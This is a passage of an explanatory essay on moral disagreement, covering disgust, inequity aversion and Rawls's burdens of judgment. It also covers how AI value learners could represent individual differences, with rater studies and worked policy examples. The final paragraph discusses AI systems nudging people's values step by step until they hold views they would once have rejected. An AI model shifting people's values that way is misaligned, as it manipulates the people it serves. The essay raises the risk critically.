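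The same questions apply to Owen's dislike of inequality. It may be partly genetic too, so if genetic influence discredited a view, it would discredit both his and Ruth's. It can also lead people to do things that are hard to defend. People who dislike having less than others may pay to make a richer stranger poorer, which Ruth could call envy. That charge doesn't fit the dislike of having more than others, since acting on it costs people money, but in the Danish survey both dislikes predicted support for redistribution about equally well. Some of that support may therefore come from a feeling that egalitarians would not want to rely on.

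Owen could answer that his feeling responds to how people fare compared with one another, which matters morally, while disgust mostly responds to signs of infection. But this assumes that equality matters morally and purity doesn't, which is part of what he and Ruth disagree about. The origins of their feelings can't settle this, so they would have to argue about equality and purity directly.

### Rawls and the burdens of judgment

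If some moral disagreement is permanent, people who disagree need a way to live under the same laws. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls argued that a government may use force only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens can reasonably be expected to endorse. Those essentials can't rest on Catholicism, or on the theory that only happiness matters, because reasonable people reject both. But Rawls hoped that citizens with different worldviews could each support the same liberal principles for their own moral reasons. He called this an overlapping consensus.

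Rawls attributed persistent disagreement among reasonable people to what he called the burdens of judgment. Evidence is often hard to assess, moral concepts are vague, and people weigh considerations differently and have different life experiences. There are also often good reasons on both sides, and no society can realize every value at once. Caven thinks Rawls mostly asserted these points without explaining them. The TEA model would explain why people weigh considerations and interpret concepts differently, and it adds genes as a cause alongside life experience.

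Caven hopes this would make people more tolerant. If Ruth thinks Owen supports a wealth tax only because he is envious or irrational, she may see no need to justify the tax laws to him. She has more reason to look for terms they can both accept if she thinks a decent and sensible person could weigh equality as he does.

The philosopher Leif Wenar objects that people can be tolerant without accepting the burdens of judgment. The Catholic Church supports religious freedom, for example, but in his view it attributes unbelief to causes such as temptation. Caven replies that supporting religious freedom is not enough, because a Catholic could do so and still want to ban abortion or blasphemy for reasons that only Catholics accept. The reply is good, but it doesn't show that learning about the psychology of disagreement makes people more tolerant. Ruth might take Caven's explanation as proof that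 Owen's politics are just a feeling, and respect them less. Researchers could test this by giving some people the explanation and then asking everyone whether the law should accommodate their opponents.

Caven concedes that some people would not become reasonable in Rawls's sense even if most responded as he hopes. If feelings help to determine how much values count, a few people will always care so much about other values, such as purity, that they put them above liberal ones. They would want the state to enforce those values even on people who reasonably reject them.

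Caven thinks such people still have a practical reason not to impose their values, presumably because they can't expect to persuade everyone else and trying to force them would mean constant conflict. This brings him closer to political realists, who think societies have to settle for a compromise that reflects the balance of power. Rawls rejected such compromises as unstable, because a group that accepts one only out of weakness may abandon it when it grows stronger. Caven thinks Rawls's followers should accept that some citizens will support liberal institutions only for practical reasons. That is probably realistic, but it doesn't answer Rawls's worry, because people who want the law to enforce sexual purity would have much less practical reason to restrain themselves if they became a large majority.

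## What does it mean for systems that learn human values?

An AI system meant to act on human values first has to learn what they are. Value learning means building a system that infers what people value from their behavior, judgments or words. Such a system would learn different things from Ruth than from Owen, and how it should handle those differences depends partly on what a value is.

### Values as concepts with feelings attached

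Kaj Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, seems to have been the first to define values for value learning in terms of feelings. He argued that preferences between options, which economists usually study, leave out too much. Someone addicted to a drug may want it and also want to stop wanting it, but his choices show only the first desire. A list of preferences also gives no guidance in new situations. Under American law, landowners once controlled all the air above their land. When airplanes arrived, Congress made the airways public, probably because this cost landowners little and made air travel possible. Nobody could reach that conclusion without knowing why people cared about owning land.

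Sotala took his definition from reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error to get as much reward as it can. There, the value of a situation is the reward expected to follow from it. A kitchen has value for a hungry person because it leads to food. Sotala suggested that people form concepts by grouping situations that have led to similar rewards, and that each concept gains a good or bad feeling that reflects its value, so people come to care about the concept for its own sake. These feelings can also spread to related situations. Someone afraid of snakes may turn down a trip to the zoo, and later become anxious about any situation in which a friend might suggest one.

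On this definition, a value learner should first map what a particular person finds rewarding or unpleasant, including food, pain, emotions and moral intuitions. It should then map the person's concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use this map to rank possible outcomes. People who find different things rewarding will end up with different values. If the thought of casual sex has always disgusted Ruth but not Owen, only her concept of it will carry a strongly bad feeling. This account is close to the TEA model, and Sotala also drew on Haidt to explain how culture shapes moral intuitions.

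He admitted that his proposal was too vague to make new predictions and did not fully explain inner conflicts like the addict's. The proposal also left out research in which less emotional people tended to make more utilitarian judgments, a result it would not have predicted. Because wanting something and liking it involve distinct brain processes, he had to choose between them, and he chose liking but called this a preliminary conjecture.

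Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, went further and argued that feeling is part of every moral judgment. An AI system's measure of how good something is should therefore depend on who is judging. Instead of scoring only the outcome, U(s′), they would score the whole change from situation s, through action a, to situation s′, as person x perceives it:

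Uₓ(s, a, s′)

Ruth and Owen can then score the same one-night stand differently even if they agree on everything that comes of it.

### Why an average can mislead

Suppose a learner has to choose between two economic policies. Policy P scores 10 for total wealth and 0 for equality, and policy Q scores 0 for total wealth and 10 for equality. Everyone agrees on these scores. But 60% of people give equality a weight of 0.2 and wealth a weight of 0.8, while the other 40% do the opposite. A learner that fits a single weight to everyone will arrive at the average weight for equality:

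0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44

It will score P at 5.6 and Q at 4.4 and pick P, which is worth 8 to the first group and only 2 to the second.

P isn't necessarily the wrong choice. It would win a vote, and it also has the higher average worth if we can compare one person's scores with another's. The trouble is that the learner doesn't know how badly P treats the minority. Suppose there is also a compromise, policy R:

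| Policy | Wealth | Equality | Worth to the 60% | Worth to the 40% | Score at the average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 5.6 |
| Q | 0 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 4.4 |
| R | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The learner still picks P, because P scores 0.1 more than R. It would make the same choice in a country where everyone really had a weight of 0.44 and P was worth 5.6 to each person. A learner with both weights could at least report that R would nearly triple what the minority gets.

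Averaging is harder to defend when the system can treat people separately, as when it advises each person on which charity to support. If P and Q were charities, a system that used the average would recommend P to everyone, which is bad advice for 40% of them. A system that knew each person's weight could give each of them a recommendation worth 8 to that person.

### What raters' moral concerns predict

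AI developers already face this problem when they pay people to label text as offensive or harmful and train systems to imitate the labels. When raters disagree, developers often use the majority's label. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reexamined HateXplain, a collection of social media posts labeled by several people. The raters disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts. For 42.6% of 950 disputed posts in a separate test set, they disagreed only over whether the post was hate speech or merely offensive. This suggests that raters draw the line between the two in different places, though some may just have found these posts hard to classify.

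Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, tested whether moral concerns help explain such disagreements. They had 4,309 people in 21 countries rate the offensiveness of online comments on a five-point scale and then fill in the newer Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, compared with 2.9% for countries and 0.7% for larger regions. People who scored one point above their country's average on care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. For purity, the difference was 0.05 points.

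These links are statistically clear but very weak. The ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. Even if purity scores had a standard deviation of one point, a large spread on a 1-to-5 scale, purity would account for less than 1% of the differences between individuals, and care for about 3%. One of the purity items also concerns foul language, so part of the link between purity and offensiveness comes from this overlap in content.

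Small differences can still affect whose values a system reflects. Davani and colleagues also examined Perspective API, a commercial tool for detecting toxic comments, and found that its ratings were slightly closer to those of people who scored high on care. This could have happened without its developers intending it.

Later research has found moral differences among raters without showing that they explain much. *D3CODE* (2024) sorted raters from the same eight regions into six groups with similar moral concerns. One group agreed most with every part of the questionnaire and another agreed least with most of it, which may partly reflect how people use rating scales. *Just a strange pic* (2025) examined comments people wrote while judging whether AI-generated images were safe. Comments that expressed purity or care were associated with higher harm ratings and slightly less agreement among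 raters. But people may have written about purity because they had already decided that an image was harmful.

Developers also can't easily guess people's moral concerns from their age or gender. *That is Unacceptable* (2025) found no significant relationship between raters' scores on the moral foundations and their gender, age or role in the dispute they were judging. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) notes that individual values predict safety labels better than demographic groups do, but are expensive to collect, so it uses the values of a person's culture instead. If countries account for as little of the variation as they did in Davani's study, this substitute will miss most of the disagreement.

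*Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) comes closer to the question of moral concepts, because its raters classified texts by the moral concerns they express. It compared a language model that gives one answer for everybody with one that has extra layers to represent individual raters. These are the improvements in F1, a measure of accuracy that counts both false alarms and misses:

| Foundation | Texts about upholding it | Texts about violating it | Average |
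|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 7.1% | 13.7% | 10.4% |
| Fairness | 5.3% | 8.2% | 6.8% |
| Loyalty | 10.8% | 11.9% | 11.4% |
| Authority | 18.1% | 21.7% | 19.9% |
| Purity | 26.5% | 12.1% | 19.3% |

On average, knowing who the rater was helped much more for purity than for care or fairness. This fits the idea that people understand purity in more varied ways. However, purity's lead over care comes entirely from texts about upholding these values. For texts about violations, which Caven's examples mostly concern, knowing the rater helped slightly less for purity than for care, though still more than for fairness.

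### Learning the values of individuals and groups

If people differ, a system could try to learn a separate description of each one. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had one language model read some of a person's past answers and write a short description of the values behind them. A second model then used this "value profile" to predict the person's other answers. The researchers compared this with giving the second model the past answers themselves, demographic facts or nothing.

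Past answers helped most. On the four large datasets tested, the profiles kept more than 70% of the useful information in those answers. Demographics usually added little, except in a survey of political opinions, where knowing people's politics helped a great deal.

The researchers also sorted people into groups that shared a profile. For the political survey and a set of judgments about toxic chatbot conversations, two groups captured more than half of the useful information, and eight did about as well as a separate profile for each person. The two groups in the toxicity data differed mainly in how sensitive they were to toxic language of any kind, which resembles Landy and Piazza's suspicion that some people judge everything more harshly. In the other two datasets, a few groups captured much less.

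In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to rate how harmful 150 requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. They also collected unusually detailed information about the raters, including their moral foundations, empathy, general values and politics. These traits accounted for 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% with combinations of traits included. Features of the requests accounted for 27%. Li and colleagues point out that traits could not have explained much here, because most of the variation was between requests rather than between people.

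They then tested how well language models could predict a person's ratings of 50 requests. When GPT-4.1 was given the average ratings of 100 other requests, its predictions were off by 25.4 points. A written profile of the person's values reduced the error to 23.3 points, and the person's own ratings of those 100 requests reduced it to 19.6. So a system can learn a good deal about how individuals differ, but written profiles of their values seem to miss some of it.

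In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) build the distinction between values and their weights into the system. People compare pairs of behaviors, judging which they prefer overall and which better serves a particular value, such as safety. From these judgments, the system learns one meaning for each value, shared by the whole society, and a set of weights for each group of similar people.

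The researchers tested this on simulated people. In one test, 15 firefighters had five different ways of weighing professional conduct against saving lives no matter what. The learner usually found four groups, and it reproduced about 97% of the firefighters' overall preferences, compared with 92% for a leading alternative. In the other test, 28 drivers had 14 different ways of weighing speed of arrival, safety and comfort. The learner found four to six groups and reproduced about 91% of the drivers' preferences, compared with 89% for the alternative.

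However, all the simulated people in each test meant the same thing by each value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that real societies nearly agree on such meanings, and give medicine as an example. That assumption may be reasonable for comfort in a car, but it is much less reasonable for justice or for purity, a word that psychologists alone use in at least nine senses.

### Weights, concepts or dispositions

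A value learner could learn how much weight each person gives each value, what each person understands by it, or the dispositions that may underlie both. Researchers often don't make clear what they want a system to learn. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) reviewed 281 papers on making language systems behave in socially desirable ways. Many did not specify which values or norms they meant, and few justified their design choices with a theory.

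Weights are the easiest to learn, since six values require only six numbers per person. But verdicts alone don't show whether people differ in how much weight they give a value or in what they mean by it, so a learner that assumes everyone has the same concepts can be badly wrong about their values. Suppose the second value in the policy example is justice instead of equality. Owen gives P a 0 for justice and Q a 10. Ruth thinks Q takes money from people who earned it honestly, so she gives P a 10 and Q a 0. P is also better for wealth, so she prefers P however much she cares about justice. A learner that uses Owen's scores for both people will estimate that Ruth's weight for justice is below 0.5, even if it is 0.9. It might later predict that she would approve of seizing a family's shop to make the country richer, which she would consider a serious injustice.

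Learning each person's concepts would avoid this mistake but require far more information. With six values and 200 kinds of act, a system would have to learn up to 1,200 scores per person. A more flexible learner can also explain the same behavior in too many ways. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues try to learn both the meanings and weights of values from what people do in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They discuss the long-standing problem that many sets of goals can produce identical behavior. For example, if the quickest road is also the safest, a driver who takes it hasn't shown whether she cares more about speed or safety.

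A learner wouldn't have to ask about all 200 acts if it knew which ones a person considers similar. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) gives the example of a household robot that is penalized for stealing candy. It should then avoid worse acts of the same kind without trying them. In the paper's experiment, a learner repeatedly chose among ten actions from a list of 50 and received a reward based on how moral people had rated its choice. Learners learned faster and chose fewer harmful actions when their measure of how similar actions are was closer to people's.

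Their mathematical analysis covers a single teacher, so it also applies to individual differences. The more the learner's sense of similarity differs from the teacher's, the larger its errors on new actions. Ruth may see a one-night stand as similar to sacrilege, while Owen sees it as similar to a game of tennis. A learner with only one sense of similarity will generalize incorrectly from what at least one of them teaches it.

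Learning dispositions is the most ambitious option. If a system had an estimate of how easily Ruth is disgusted, it might predict her view of something she has never considered, such as meat grown from human cells. To make that estimate, it would need her answers to a questionnaire, recordings of her bodily reactions, or enough data on her behavior to make a guess.

This is also the most intrusive option. A record of how much various sexual acts disgust someone is close to a record of their sexual attitudes, and an employer or a government could use it to guess their religion and politics. Sorensen and colleagues raise a similar concern about value profiles, which are guesses about things people may not want to reveal. They suggest people could write their own profiles and decide what to include.

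Even at a correlation of 0.40, a system that used disgust sensitivity to guess whether people are stricter than average about purity would guess wrong for 37% of them.

### Do dispositions add anything to stated values?

Even if Caven is right, a system may not need to know about people's dispositions. Suppose disgust sensitivity affects people's verdicts only by making them care more about purity. Then a system that knows exactly how much Ruth cares about purity can't predict her verdicts any better by also learning how sensitive she is to disgust.

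People's statements about their values are noisy, so measuring disgust sensitivity could help a little in predicting their verdicts. Suppose that concern for purity correlates at 0.6 with people's verdicts and at 0.4 with disgust sensitivity, and that a questionnaire measures this concern with a reliability of 0.7. The questionnaire alone would account for 25.2% of the variation in verdicts, and adding disgust sensitivity would raise that only to 25.8%. Asking a few more questions about purity would probably help more, and would be less intrusive.

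The results from *PluriHarms* support the same conclusion, since a person's past ratings predicted new ones better than a description of her values did. But Li and colleagues did not measure disgust sensitivity or inequity aversion. They also condensed their psychological measures into three broad factors, one of which combined purity with tradition and authority. Even if broad traits predict very little overall, a specific disposition might predict how people judge a specific kind of request, such as one for sexual content.

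Dispositions such as disgust sensitivity seem most likely to help a learner predict people's judgments when they have not stated relevant values or judged similar cases before. Researchers could test this by asking people about familiar acts, such as casual sex, and unfamiliar ones, such as eating meat grown from human cells. If disgust sensitivity improved predictions only for the unfamiliar acts, a learner would have some reason to use it, but only for those acts.

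### The feelings people have and the ones they endorse

A system that learned Owen's values only from his feelings would treat his disgust at a sexual practice as a moral objection, even if he thinks the practice is permissible, and might support a ban on his behalf. Asking him which values he endorses would avoid this mistake, but people can endorse a value because it sounds admirable and then do little to act on it.

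Aliman and Kester favor including feelings because they think a system that leaves them out is more likely to violate people's moral intuitions. Sorensen and colleagues would have the system infer a profile, which the person could then correct. They compare this to Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgments of particular cases until the two fit together. They also argue that it is fairer to represent people by values they endorse than by characteristics they didn't choose, such as where they were born. Disgust sensitivity is partly genetic, so the same argument counts against representing Ruth by how easily she is disgusted.

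Endorsed values are probably the safer default for a system that acts on someone's behalf, since the person can correct the system's mistakes about them. But feelings matter to how well someone's life goes. If Owen has to live beside a foul-smelling factory, his disgust is a good reason to help him, whatever he thinks about purity. A system could keep separate records of what disgusts him and what he thinks is wrong.

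Some researchers hope to work out what people would value if they reflected more. Sotala doubts that reflection leads each person to a single answer. An intuition that loses to another may become weaker, so the order in which people consider moral questions can affect the values they end up with. If Ruth first thinks about casual sex and decides that freedom matters more than purity, she may then care less about purity when she thinks about human cloning. If she instead starts with cloning and decides that purity matters more, she may then judge casual sex more harshly.

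People could also still disagree widely after reflection. In the policy example, people prefer P if they give equality a weight below 0.5. For everyone to prefer P, the minority's weight would have to fall from 0.8 to below 0.5, which is more than five-sixths of the way to the average of 0.44. If that weight depends on a lasting dislike of inequality, as Caven thinks, reflection alone may not move it that far. Reflection may reduce Ruth and Owen's disagreement about wealth taxes more than their disagreement about casual sex, since the tax dispute probably depends more on facts.

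Sotala was more hopeful, because changes in a culture's customs can greatly change its members' values. He suggested that AI systems might nudge people toward values that as many of them as possible could accept, provided that each person, judging by their existing values, approved of the nudging. But Ruth's values would change along the way, and with them what she approves of, so she might accept each of ten small nudges and end up with views she would have rejected at the start. To respect her present values, a system would have to ask her about the values she could end up with as well as about the next nudge.
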